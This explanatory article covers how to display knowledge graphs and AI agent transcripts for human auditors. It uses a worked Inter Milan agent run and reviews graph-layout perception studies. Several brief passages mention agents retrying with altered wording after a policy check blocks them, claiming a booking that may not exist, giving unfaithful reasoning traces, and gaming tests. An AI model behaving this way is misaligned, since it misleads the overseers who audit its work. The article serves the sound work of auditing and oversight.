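# Displaying large knowledge graphs and AI agents' reasoning for human audit

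## What is being shown, and what must an auditor find out?

Interfaces for auditing AI agents display the stores of facts that an agent can look up and the record of what it did. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code editor, and takes a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. An auditor, who usually did not watch the agent work, has to judge whether the result is sound and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act directly on the systems they connect to. It lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks.

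### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which nodes stand for entities (people, places, events) and edges, the links between nodes, stand for named relations. A single fact takes the form of a triple, written as subject, relation, object:

- (Santiago, capital of, Chile)
- (Santa Lucía, city, Santiago)
- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese)

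The Chilean facts come from *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial whose running example is a tourist board. The Australian facts come from *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system in which a language model searches a knowledge graph. A node-link diagram shows nodes as dots or boxes and edges as lines. The lines need arrowheads to show the direction of each relation, such as that Santiago is the capital of Chile.

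Triples that share an entity join into a path. For example, one triple links Canberra to Australia, and another links Australia to Anthony Albanese. *GraphWalker* (2026) writes a path of *l* relations as e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₗ→ eₗ, where each *e* is an entity and each *r* a relation. A reasoning path is the sequence of facts or steps that leads from a question to an agent's answer, and it may include steps outside the graph.

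Most knowledge graphs also have a schema, which sets out the types of node and edge, their properties and the constraints on them. *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a blueprint. A schema might allow "capital of" only between a city and a country, but it does not guarantee that the facts are complete. Hogan and colleagues explain that maintainers represent incomplete information by leaving an edge out. In their example graph, a food truck festival has no start or end date because nobody has entered one. An auditor who sees no line between two nodes therefore cannot tell whether the relation is false or unknown.

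Some facts have more than two parts. A coach's spell at a football club involves a person, a club, a start date and an end date. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, stores such a fact as an unnamed node with one edge to each part. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) call these nodes records in *Delegate or Pay*, and the run they describe depends on them.

### One agent run, step by step

An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final report. Terrenzi and Ayvaz follow a short run on the question "who is the head coach of inter milan?" Their agent works by making tool calls. In each call, the language model names a tool and supplies its inputs, a program carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model.

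1. The model calls *step*, starting from Inter Milan, with the goal "head coach". The club has 199 relations in Freebase. A second, cheaper model, which writes no text and only assigns probabilities to given options, picks the relation for managers. The tool retrieves 73 records.
2. The model calls *filter*, asking for terms with no end date or the latest one. The cheaper model judges all 73 records and keeps 3.
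3. The model calls *select*, asking for the latest start date, and gets the record of Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013.
4. The model calls *finish* with its answer and the facts it cites. Ordinary code checks that the answer occurs in those facts.

The answer passes that check, but Mazzarri left Inter in 2014, so the graph supports an answer that is years out of date. An auditor has to distinguish between what the graph supports and what is true.

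The language model that directed this search received short summaries, not the 199 relations or the 73 records. The summaries gave the number of rows a step returned, the relation the cheaper model had chosen, and the names of two runners-up. An auditor who asks what the agent saw therefore needs two answers, one for each model.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an agent's attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The reasoning trace is what the model writes while working towards an answer. *GraphWalk* (2026) gives its agent a *think* tool for writing this reasoning. The tool returns the agent's text unchanged, and its only effect is to leave that text in the record. Terrenzi and Ayvaz, by contrast, drop the reasoning text of earlier turns from the history that the model reads, so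 an auditor could consult it only if someone had logged it elsewhere. Even a full reasoning trace is the model's own account, so an auditor needs separate evidence of its faithfulness, meaning the degree to which a stated reason affected the decision.

A complete transcript can still be misleading about the result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but an auditor has to check the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists.

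On longer tasks, an agent often starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent works in its own context (the text available to the model) and returns condensed findings. An auditor who opens only the lead agent's transcript will see those findings but not the searches and discarded pages behind them.

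### Three graphs that are easily confused

Tools for auditing agents draw several different things as dots and lines. The knowledge graph holds the facts the agent could have consulted. The reasoning path is the route to the answer, often a tiny part of that graph. The nodes of an action graph are the agent's own tool calls, files, tests and claims. The Inter Milan run yields all three.

| Graph | What the nodes are | In the Inter Milan run | Recorded or inferred |
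|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Entities | The club, its 199 relations, the 73 manager records and the rest of Freebase | Recorded, provided someone kept the version that the agent used |
| Reasoning path | Entities or steps on the way to the answer | Inter Milan → one manager record → Walter Mazzarri | Queries and results recorded; reliance on them inferred |
| Action graph | Tool calls, files, checks, claims | *step* → *filter* → *select* → *finish* | Calls and their order recorded; the meaning of many links inferred |

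The reasoning path causes the most trouble because it looks like a plain extract from the log. *Search-on-Graph* (2025) describes a system in which the agent moves through a knowledge graph with a single search tool. It calls the system's traces fully interpretable because tool calls record every step. The log does record every search, but a search may return dozens of neighbouring facts, and the log does not mark which of them the model used. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a trace records what each step did, but the reader must infer what the step relied on.

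A path may also include steps that aren't in the graph. In the Think-on-Graph example, someone asks which party has the majority in the country where Canberra is located. The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, so the agent finds the prime minister, Albanese, in the graph and then supplies his party from what the model learned in training. If an interface draws that last step like the others, it implies that the party also came from the graph.

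*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the recorded parts of an action graph from the interpreted parts. The tool parses a coding agent's transcript by fixed rules, so the bottom layer of the graph is a copy of what happened. A language model then groups those entries into larger units and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". These groups and links are interpretations, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. For example, the model may add a "supports" link from a test to a claim that the test does not support.

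### What an audit asks

One definition of *audit* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is an "independent review and examination of records and activities" to assess controls and compliance with policy. Here, the word means that someone who did not do the work checks what an agent did, on what grounds, and whether it had permission.

Debugging aims to find and fix faults. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing, which let them find and fix the causes. Someone debugging a system can also change it and run it again. Live monitoring is meant to raise an alarm or block an action while the agent is still working. Nian and colleagues argue that blocking does not replace audit, because an action that the monitor allowed still needs a trace and a human override still needs a recorded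 origin. These activities share data, and many products support both debugging and monitoring. But Kim and colleagues distinguish visibility from auditability, and a log that helps an engineer find a failed tool call may lack the approval records an auditor needs.

Nian and colleagues break an audit verdict into five parts: the action, the context in which it occurred, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. This is a position paper, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their scheme centres on compliance, but an auditor who must also judge a conclusion needs to ask about evidence, including evidence that the agent passed over. Together these concerns give five questions.

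- *What happened?* A log may show that an agent queried a database and omit both the query and the data that came back. The action then appears in the record, yet nobody can reconstruct it.
- *Which evidence supports the conclusion?* Reviewers tend to work backwards, according to Kim and colleagues: from a claim to the file or table behind it, then to the action that produced the file and to any check on it. This requires provenance, the recorded origin of a fact, file or claim and the steps that produced it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that without stored provenance an auditor is left guessing after the fact which retrieved record caused a behaviour.
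- *What did the agent ignore?* In the Inter Milan run the answer is 198 relations and 70 manager records at the first two steps. Sun and colleagues draw the relations that their agent discarded as dashed lines, so a reader can at least see that there were alternatives.
- *What is missing from the record?* Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer data and sends an email. The log shows both actions. It omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, a retry with altered wording and a human approval. With those entries gone, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. Silence is ambiguous too: a log without an approval may mean that nobody approved, or that nobody recorded it.
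- *Did the agent have authority to act?* Suppose a rule requires user approval before a certain tool runs. The record can show compliance, show a violation, or leave the matter undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove a simple result: if none of the relevant steps carries a field that the rule needs, the record cannot settle the rule, however many events it holds. Authority may also pass from a user to an agent, then to a sub-agent and an outside service, and a log that names only the last of these does not show who asked.

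A display cannot restore information that is missing from the underlying record. It can show where the gap is, or hide the gap by drawing a line across it.

### Detail against attention

Even if the record is good, the auditor still has to read it, and a single research run can produce almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who build tools for reading transcripts at the UK AI Security Institute, say that expert reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. They add that a final score is quick to read but hides discarded strategies, changes of course, recoveries and attempts to game the test.

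Whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before knowing what the auditor will need. This is difficult even for the four-step football run. A reasonable one-line summary would be that the agent named Walter Mazzarri and cited a supporting record, but this omits the 2013 start date, the detail most likely to make a reader suspect that the answer is out of date.

Designers usually start from a principle in Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The screen first shows the whole collection in coarse form. The user then zooms in on a region of interest, filters out what is irrelevant, and opens single items to read them in full. For an agent run, that could mean a timeline of phases, then the tool calls within one phase, then the exact text of one call and its result. Shneiderman added three further tasks: relating items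 to one another, keeping a history of the user's steps, and extracting a subset for use elsewhere. All three matter in an audit because reviewers have to connect a claim with its source and later show a colleague how they reached the finding.

Shneiderman drew the principle from his own design projects and called it only a starting point. He also called network drawing an "old but still imperfect art", and practitioners interviewed by Li and colleagues often found node-link diagrams of large knowledge graphs ineffective. Auditors face a further difficulty because people zoom in where the overview gives them a reason to. If the overview folds a blocked email and its retry into one item labelled "sent message", the auditor has no reason to click through to the details.

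An overview is not always the best place to begin. Shneiderman gives the example of a map of the United States with a thousand cities. A foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list. Similarly, an auditor with a complaint about one email can start from that email and work backwards.

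## How large can a drawn graph grow before people misread it?

Readers who trace connections by eye through a node-link diagram start to fail more often than they succeed at somewhere between 50 and 100 nodes, depending on the number of edges. That range comes mainly from one laboratory experiment, and other tasks have other limits. Organisations keep far larger graphs. *The Ubiquity of Large Graphs and Surprising Challenges of Graph Processing* (Sahu, Mhedhbi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 89 users of graph software and found that graphs with more than a billion edges were common and that users named visualisation among their most pressing problems.

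### How software places the nodes

Triples record how entities are related but not where to draw them, so software has to choose their positions. The usual method is force-directed layout, which treats nodes as particles that repel one another and edges as springs.

1. The program gives every node a starting position, often at random.
2. It works out the repulsion between every pair of nodes, which is stronger the closer they are.
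3. It works out the pull or push of each edge, which acts like a spring with a preferred length.
4. It moves each node a little way in the direction of the combined force on it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the nodes settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

*TopoAlign* (2026) gives the quantity that the program tries to make as small as possible. If *d* is the distance on the screen between two nodes, it is:

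Σ (over edges) (*d* − ℓ)² + Σ (over all pairs of nodes) *k*/*d*

Here ℓ is the preferred edge length and *k* sets the strength of the repulsion. The first sum grows when edges are too long or too short, and the second grows when nodes crowd together. Neither depends on what a node or a relation means. The nodes for two people may be drawn side by side because they share neighbours, or because there was room. *Context-KG* (2026) describes a tool that instead gives each type of node its own region of the screen.

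### Crossings and hairballs

The formula also leaves out crossings, where the eye can slip onto the wrong line. The number of possible crossings grows faster than the number of edges. A hundred edges make 4,950 pairs that might cross, and 200 edges make 19,900. A flat drawing of *n* nodes can have at most 3*n* − 6 edges without a crossing, and each further edge adds at least one. For 50 nodes the limit is 144 edges, so any flat drawing of a graph with 50 nodes and 300 edges has at least 156 crossings.

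Ordinary drawings have many more crossings than necessary. Minimising crossings is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as graphs grow. *Learning Where to Start* (Hu, Brand and colleagues, 2026) tested layout methods on 1,000 graphs of up to 109 nodes. The widely used program neato averaged 57 crossings per graph, while the theoretical minimum was about 8. The paper's new method, a trained model that proposes better starting positions, reached the minimum on about 39% of the graphs for which it is known. That is a real gain for small diagrams, but on a second test set, with 309 to 999 nodes per graph, neato averaged 242,000 crossings. Removing nine tenths of them would still leave about 24,000, far more than anyone could follow.

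Drawings like these are called hairballs. Many real graphs have a few hubs with very many edges, and almost any two nodes are only a few steps apart. The springs therefore pull nearly all the nodes towards the middle, the repulsion spreads them into a disc, and lines cover the disc. Knowledge graphs have plenty of hubs. For example, the club in the Inter Milan run had 199 relations, one of which led to 73 records.

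### Why a rerun can move everything

A force-directed program can often settle into any of several arrangements, and the random starting layout helps determine which one it reaches. The starting layout matters most when the program stops early, according to *Initial Placement for Fruchterman–Reingold Force Model With Coordinate Newton Direction* (2024), and may matter less after many rounds.

Hu and colleagues measured how much a drawing changes with the random seed by redrawing 200 small graphs with new seeds. They scored each pair of drawings from 0 (the same shape, ignoring rotation, mirroring and size) to 1 (no resemblance). With neato, the median score was 0.004, so at least half the pairs were nearly identical, but a quarter scored about 0.49 or more. With sfdp, a program that uses springs and repulsion, the median was 0.18.

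They also added a single edge to each graph and redrew it. The sfdp drawings moved by a median of 0.14 or 0.22, depending on how far apart the newly joined nodes had been, which is about as much as they moved when nothing in the graph had changed. An auditor comparing such drawings from before and after an update to a knowledge graph therefore cannot tell from the movement whether any facts changed. Saving the random seed only partly solves this, because an edit can still shift the layout. Drawings that the team had optimised for few crossings moved more after an edit than neato's did, so a designer may have to choose between fewer crossings and a more stable layout.

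Li and colleagues, who interviewed 19 knowledge graph practitioners, also report that users have to reorient themselves whenever the layout changes. One interviewee's team of biologists avoids this by always projecting its data onto a standard chart of biochemical pathways, a kind of network biologists already know.

### What computers can draw and what people can read

Computing time also limits how large a drawn graph can grow. A plain force-directed program compares every pair of nodes in every round, which means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 nodes. Faster programs approximate these comparisons. For example, ForceAtlas2, the default layout in the popular graph tool Gephi, treats distant clumps of nodes roughly as single bodies. Jacomy, Venturini and colleagues (2014) say in *ForceAtlas2, a Continuous Graph Layout Algorithm for Handy Network Visualization* that they built it for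 networks of 10 to 10,000 nodes.

Once the positions have been computed, drawing them on the screen takes little computation. *MedViz* (2026) describes a browser tool for medical literature that sends all its points to the graphics processor in one batch, and the processor can handle millions in parallel. Fast drawing doesn't guarantee that a person can read the result. *Browsing Large Graphs with Tile Pyramids and Sleeve Routing in the Browser* (2026) presents another fast renderer, which still limits the number of items in each tile of the picture.

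Bigger screens help with some tasks. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which increasing the display from 2 to 32 megapixels let researchers show 20 times as much data. People took three times as long, and their accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. But they were searching for and comparing items, and the survey warns against assuming the same result for following connections.

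The same survey shows that researchers had done little to test how large a graph people can read. It covers 152 experiments on node-link diagrams published up to March 2018. The median graph had about 50 nodes and 73 edges. Sizes clustered at 20, 50 and 100 nodes, which suggests that researchers were picking round numbers, and 28 studies did not report the number of nodes. Twenty-four studies used more than 500 nodes, but 20 of those tested interactive tools that extract parts of a graph. The largest graph had 113 million nodes, and participants only had to judge how similar it looked to other graphs. Based on earlier experiments, Yoghourdjian and colleagues thought node-link diagrams were reasonable for finding paths in graphs of fewer than 200 nodes, but two years later two of them had evidence that this limit was too high.

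### The shortest-path experiment

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find shortest paths in 42 graphs. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25, and two, four or six edges per node. The researchers generated them with a standard random procedure that produces hubs like those in many real networks, and drew them with a force-directed program.

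In each drawing, two nodes on opposite sides were orange. Participants had to find the shortest path between them and say how many nodes lay along it, or answer "unsure". They could not drag nodes, highlight neighbours or trace a route with the mouse.

| Edges per node | Size at which over half the answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges in a graph of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 100 nodes | 200 |
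| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

In graphs with 75 or more nodes and six edges per node, only about one answer in six was correct, no better than guessing among the six possible answers.

The last column of the table suggests that the number of edges matters at least as much as the number of nodes, and the team's own analysis supports this. They combined accuracy, time and reported difficulty into one hardness score for each drawing. The numbers of nodes, edges and crossings in the whole drawing each accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in hardness, while the length and straightness of the path itself predicted little on their own. An earlier study by Colin Ware and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but it used sparse graphs of 42 nodes, and 93% of answers were correct. People find the path quickly in an easy drawing, so its shape matters, but in a hard one they probably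 follow many wrong routes first, so the rest of the drawing slows them down.

The headline figure combines "unsure" answers with wrong ones. An audit would treat them differently, because a reviewer who is unsure can ask for another view, while one who is wrong may approve a mistake. The sample sizes in the team's statistics imply that about 300 of the 924 answers were "unsure". On the densest graphs, people did not take longer as the graphs grew, perhaps because they soon saw that the task was hopeless.

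The participants also wore a cap of 32 electrodes that recorded brain signals and a heart-rate sensor, while an eye tracker measured their pupils. The team examined theta waves, slow brain rhythms that tend to strengthen with mental effort. Activity was mainly at the back of the head for drawings that people found easy, which is consistent with judging routes by sight. It also appeared towards the front for hard drawings, which the team interpreted as a sign of more deliberate, step-by-step search.

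The researchers excluded "unsure" answers and sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. As difficulty increased, pupil size and readings from seven of nine selected electrodes rose at first and then fell. Heart-rate variability showed a less clear pattern, possibly because stress also affects it. The researchers had expected load to rise steadily, and they attribute the fall to participants giving up once the drawing became too hard, even when participants still answered with a number.

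That explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the participants whether they had given up. The brain recordings were noisy, two participants' were unusable, and the analysis covered only the five seconds before each answer. Large, dense drawings also darken the screen slightly, which widens the pupils, but this would have reduced the drop in pupil size on the hardest tasks rather than caused it. If the explanation is right, a reviewer's confident answer about a dense diagram is poor evidence that they traced anything.

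Results from shortest-path tasks alone can't establish a general size limit for drawn graphs. Finding a shortest path involves skills that an auditor needs, such as telling lines apart, checking neighbours and remembering which routes are dead ends. But a computer can find and highlight the path, which removes most of the difficulty when the auditor already knows which two nodes to ask about. People who fail at this task may also still be able to spot a cluster or a disconnected node in the same drawing. Knowledge graphs, on the other hand, could be harder to read than the test graphs, because the reader has to take in the name and direction of every relation along the path.

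### Newer experiments

In the 2020 graphs, crossings increased with size, so their effects were hard to separate. *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (Zhang, Gröne and colleagues, 2025) kept the size at 80 nodes and varied the crossings that viewers saw on the edges relevant to the task. The 28 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and could move their heads only slightly.

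| Task | Correct with few crossings | Correct with many crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Find the length of the shortest path | 67% | 44% |
| Count the neighbours two nodes share | 96% | 59% |
| Remember a highlighted path | 71% | 56% |

So crossings cause errors even when the graph gets no larger, at least in a headset. Accuracy also depends on the question. In the middle row, with few crossings, people counted shared neighbours almost perfectly but got a third of the shortest-path answers wrong on graphs of the same size. Contrary to earlier work on flat drawings, lines that crossed at narrow angles did not reduce accuracy, and the team could not explain why.

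*Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025), however, reports that path finding improved as the number of nodes increased. Its graphs were layered, with nodes arranged in ordered levels that give the reader a direction to follow. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues on random graphs, in which path finding in node-link diagrams declined quickly as nodes increased. A size limit measured on tangled, hub-heavy graphs may therefore be too strict for a record that runs in order, such as an agent's sequence of tool calls.

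*Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (2024) describes a larger online study, with 139 participants, that varied network size between groups, but it concerned clusters, not paths. Few studies test how large a graph can become before people can no longer analyse it. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey of 59 papers on user studies of networks in virtual and augmented reality, identifies only one such study and puts graphs of 121 to 249 nodes in its "large" class.

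### What practitioners use

Li and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who worked with knowledge graphs of thousands of nodes or more, including four who worked with billions of nodes. Eighteen of the 19 used node-link diagrams, but 12 said that end users could not interpret the diagrams when they showed thousands of nodes or more.

One interviewee's team had put a lot of work into an interactive graph display of its analysis, but the results "always looked like a ball of yarn", and the users preferred a table. Another interviewee noticed that once a graph became complex enough, users tended to "shut down and not trust any of it". Li and colleagues suggest that users prefer tables because they already know how to read them and often just want to look something up.

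These reports are mostly second-hand, since only two of the 19 people were consumers of results rather than builders or analysts of the graphs. Ten of the 19 worked at the same research centre. In a follow-up study, *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) directly observed 14 practitioners using a system in which a language model turns questions into database queries. The system showed results as both a graph and a table. All 14 chose the table as their main view, though some thought the graph would look good in a presentation.

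In the follow-up, the system drew each query as a small graph, and participants who found the graph's structure sensible tended to believe the answer, even when it was wrong. Since a sprawling diagram may also make people distrust sound results, auditors can't judge whether the facts are right by how much they trust the diagram.

Besides tables, another alternative to a drawn graph is a knowledge card, a one-screen summary of a single entity. Five of the practitioners in the 2023 interviews already used something like this, and Li and colleagues worked out a template with one of these practitioners. It lists the entity's main attributes, the dates of changes to it, related entities, known paths and the sources of the data. For an auditor checking one fact, the dates and sources may be more useful than a picture of the entity's neighbourhood. But the template is a design sketch, and nobody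 has tested whether it helps people find errors.

Some people who know the data still defend node-link diagrams. Nine of the 12 interviewees who build knowledge graphs use these diagrams for quick "sanity checks", to see that the graph has connected up as expected. These checks don't require following individual lines, though the builders still complained about scale. Analysts, too, tend to prefer richer views such as node-link diagrams for open-ended exploration. In a worked example in *GraphPolaris* (2026), only the familiar force-directed layouts were readable without much tuning, while other layouts were cluttered. But the example's last step, finding the best-connected authors and institutions in a research field, used a sortable table-like view.

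With a table, readers can lose the ability to move from one entity to the next and come across something unexpected. Several practitioners pointed to Wikipedia as a model that preserves this ability. Each article shows one entity in detail and links to others, and the reader never sees the whole graph.

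## What does each way of shrinking a graph hide from an auditor?

When a graph is too large to read, a tool usually omits or merges facts. Two different graphs can then look the same, and an auditor cannot see how they differ. In *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations*, Nguyen and Eades (2017) judge a drawing method by whether different graphs always produce different drawings. They show that one method fails this test by drawing identical pictures of two graphs that differ in almost 10% of their edges.

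Shrinking a graph by leaving facts out can hide a real connection, while merging facts can show a connection that does not exist. A reviewer who knows which method a tool used knows which mistake to look for.

### Filters and degree of interest

A filter keeps only the nodes or edges that meet a rule, such as facts added since 2020. Every triple and path it shows also exists in the full graph.

Removing weak links from a graph makes them look the same as links that never existed. In *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017) started with a network of 381 cooking ingredients, linking those often used together in recipes. They cut it to 258 by removing the disconnected parts and the weakest links, so that it would run smoothly in a browser. That was reasonable for an experiment on reading diagrams, but someone using the smaller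 network to audit an agent that suggests recipes could not tell a rare pairing from one that no recipe contains.

A filter can also cut a path in two. Freebase connects a football club to its managers through unnamed record nodes, so a rule that hides nodes without names would leave Inter Milan with no connection to any manager. The rule sounds like harmless tidying. Filters based on the agent's own choices carry a different risk: if the screen shows only the facts that the agent rated as relevant, the evidence it ignored is missing by design. (Researchers also prune attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside a model influenced its output.)

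Some tools score nodes instead of applying a fixed rule. Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, observed that people often picture their own neighbourhood in detail and only the major landmarks further away, and suggested that computer displays could do the same. The usual formula gives each node *x* a degree of interest that depends on the node *y* in focus:

DOI(x|y) = API(x) − D(x,y)

API(x) is the general, or "a priori", importance of *x*, and D(x,y) is its distance from the focus, often counted in edges. The program shows nodes that score above a threshold and recalculates the scores when the user moves the focus.

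Suppose a designer gives countries an importance of 3, gives manager records and dates 0, and hides anything that scores below −1. With Inter Milan in focus, Italy is two edges away, scores 3 − 2 = 1 and appears. Walter Mazzarri's record is one edge away, scores 0 − 1 = −1 and also appears. The start date on that record, which is the clue that the answer is out of date, scores 0 − 2 = −2 and is hidden. The date would appear if the auditor moved the focus to the record, but the auditor needs some reason to do that.

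Designers often measure importance by counting a node's edges, which favours famous entities over obscure ones. This would work badly for an investigator looking for a little-known company that links two others. The formula allows other measures, so a tool built for audits could give high importance to facts that have no source or that conflict with the agent's answer.

### Expanding from one node

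Instead of shrinking the whole graph, a tool can begin with a single node and load its neighbours when the user clicks. This suits an audit that starts with one disputed fact, but the picture soon outgrows the screen. In a tree-like graph where every node has 20 neighbours, three rounds of expansion bring in the following:

- The first hop adds 20 nodes.
- The second adds 20 × 19 = 380, because each of those nodes has 19 neighbours besides the one it came from.
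- The third adds 380 × 19 = 7,220, for a total of 7,620.

Two hops already bring in 400 nodes, several times the number at which people start to lose track of paths. Overlap between neighbourhoods in real graphs lowers the total, but a single hub can raise it again.

Tools therefore tend to cap the number of neighbours they load. With a cap of 25, an auditor who expands Inter Milan's managers would see about a third of the 73 records. The sort order determines whether the current manager is among them, and the screen may not show what that order is.

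If expansion has no cap, an auditor can use it to confirm that a fact is missing from the graph, at least locally. For example, if the tool has loaded every edge into and out of Mazzarri's record and none of them gives an end date, then the graph has no end date for him. The auditor still can't tell from this whether he is still in the job, or what facts the graph holds one hop beyond the edge of the picture.

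### Sampling

Sampling keeps a random part of the graph. If a program keeps each edge with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a path of three edges survives only if all three do, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Even if two nodes are joined by 100 three-edge paths that share no edges, the chance that at least one survives is under 10%.

Sampling nodes loses even more edges and paths. An edge remains only if both its nodes are kept, which happens 1% of the time at the same 10% rate. A three-edge path needs all four of its nodes, so its chance of remaining is one in 10,000.

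A sampled drawing is thus close to useless for checking how an agent got from a question to an answer. Sampling is much better for estimating how reliable a graph is overall. If an auditor checks 200 randomly chosen triples and finds 10 wrong, the error rate in the whole graph is probably between about 3% and 9%. A plain list of triples works as well as a diagram for this, but the sample has to be random. Programs that sample by walking from node to node visit hubs more often, so they collect too many facts about well-connected entities.

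### Merging nodes into groups

Aggregation replaces a group of nodes with one item on the screen. To choose the groups, programs often use community detection, which looks for sets of nodes with many edges inside them and few edges to the rest of the graph. The standard score for a grouping is its modularity:

Q = Σ (over groups) [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph, *L* is the number of edges inside the group, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. A node's degree is its number of edges. The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would fall there if the nodes kept their degrees but were connected at random.

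Two triangles connected by a single edge have seven edges in all. Each triangle has *L* = 3 and *d* = 7, so treating them as separate groups gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0, so a program that maximises Q puts the triangles in separate groups.

Nobody knows a fast way to find the best grouping of a large graph, so programs use approximate methods. The popular Louvain method starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes, one at a time, into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Visiting the nodes in a different order can produce different groups.

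The groups also depend on facts elsewhere in the graph. Merging two groups changes Q by *L*ₐᵦ/*m* − *d*ₐ*d*ᵦ/2*m*², where *L*ₐᵦ is the number of edges between them. For the two triangles, the change is 1/*m* − 49/2*m*², which is positive once the whole graph has 25 edges or more. So if the graph grows from seven edges to 25 without any change to the triangles, they score better as one group. An auditor who compares two versions of a knowledge graph could mistake such a merger for a change in the facts about the merged nodes. The standard score also leaves out the names of relations, so an "employs" edge counts the same as a "sued" edge.

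Merging nodes can make a diagram show a path that the graph does not contain. Suppose one edge runs from A to B1 and another from B2 to C. If the program merges B1 and B2 into a single node, B, the screen shows A → B → C, even though no path in the graph leads from A to C. In an audit of permissions, A might be an agent, B1 and B2 two accounts at one company, and C the payroll database. The agent is allowed to use B1, but only B2 can open the database. In the merged diagram, the agent appears to have had access to the payroll database.

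If a merged diagram keeps every edge between groups, any real path between two nodes still appears as a path between their groups. So if the diagram shows no route from one group to another, no route exists from any member of the first to any member of the second. An auditor can therefore use the diagram to rule out a connection, which a filtered graph does not allow. This guarantee fails if the tool also drops thin edges to tidy the picture, as tools often do.

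Some merging neither loses nor adds connections. In *Towards Unambiguous Edge Bundling*, Bach, Henry Riche and colleagues describe power graphs, which put nodes that share neighbours inside a common outline. If ten employees all have access to the same three systems, one line between two outlines replaces 30 edges, and a reader can recover each of them. B1 and B2 have different neighbours, so a power graph would not give them a shared line. But people need to learn the convention, because untrained readers sometimes think an outline means that the nodes inside it are closely connected to one another.

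Researchers know little about how much merging readers can cope with. Most of the large-graph studies that Yoghourdjian and colleagues surveyed did not report how many nodes were visible at once.

### Summaries by type and in words

A schema-level view merges nodes by type. All the cities become one node, all the countries another, and each relation between two types appears once. This can reduce millions of triples to a few dozen boxes and lines, which helps readers learn what kinds of questions the graph could answer.

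A schema-level view also produces false paths, as other kinds of merging do. In the Australian example, it would show City –capital of→ Country –prime minister→ Person. That path exists for Canberra but not for Sydney, which is not a national capital. If the view comes from the declared schema instead of the data, it shows only what the maintainers allow, so it may include a relation that no stored fact uses.

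Counts make these views more useful to an auditor. A line between clubs and managers might be labeled "3,100 of 4,000 clubs". The auditor then knows that an agent looking up managers would have found nothing for 900 clubs, a gap nearly impossible to notice by browsing clubs one at a time.

Newer tools describe groups in prose. *An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering* (Ramkumar, 2025) presents TRACE, which merges communities in a knowledge graph into "meta-nodes", has a language model summarise each one, and lets users trace the path to an answer. Ramkumar reports that the interface did well on complex queries in a user study but that paths of several hops remained a challenge. Merging is most likely to distort these paths, although they are also hard to follow in other displays.

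A written summary can go wrong in ways that a merged node cannot. It may be accurate but omit the fact that matters, like the one-line summary of the Inter Milan run, and the model may add something from its training that no triple in the group contains. Linking each sentence to the triples behind it lets an auditor catch additions but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence and therefore no link.

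### Bundling edges

Edge bundling leaves the nodes in place and pulls edges that run in roughly the same direction into shared curves. This tidies the drawing, and thick bundles show which parts of the graph have many connections between them. But a reader who follows one edge into a bundle may not be able to tell which node it leads to. *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) points out that two edges with no node in common can appear to swap ends. If one edge joins P to Q and another joins R to S, the drawing may seem to connect P to S.

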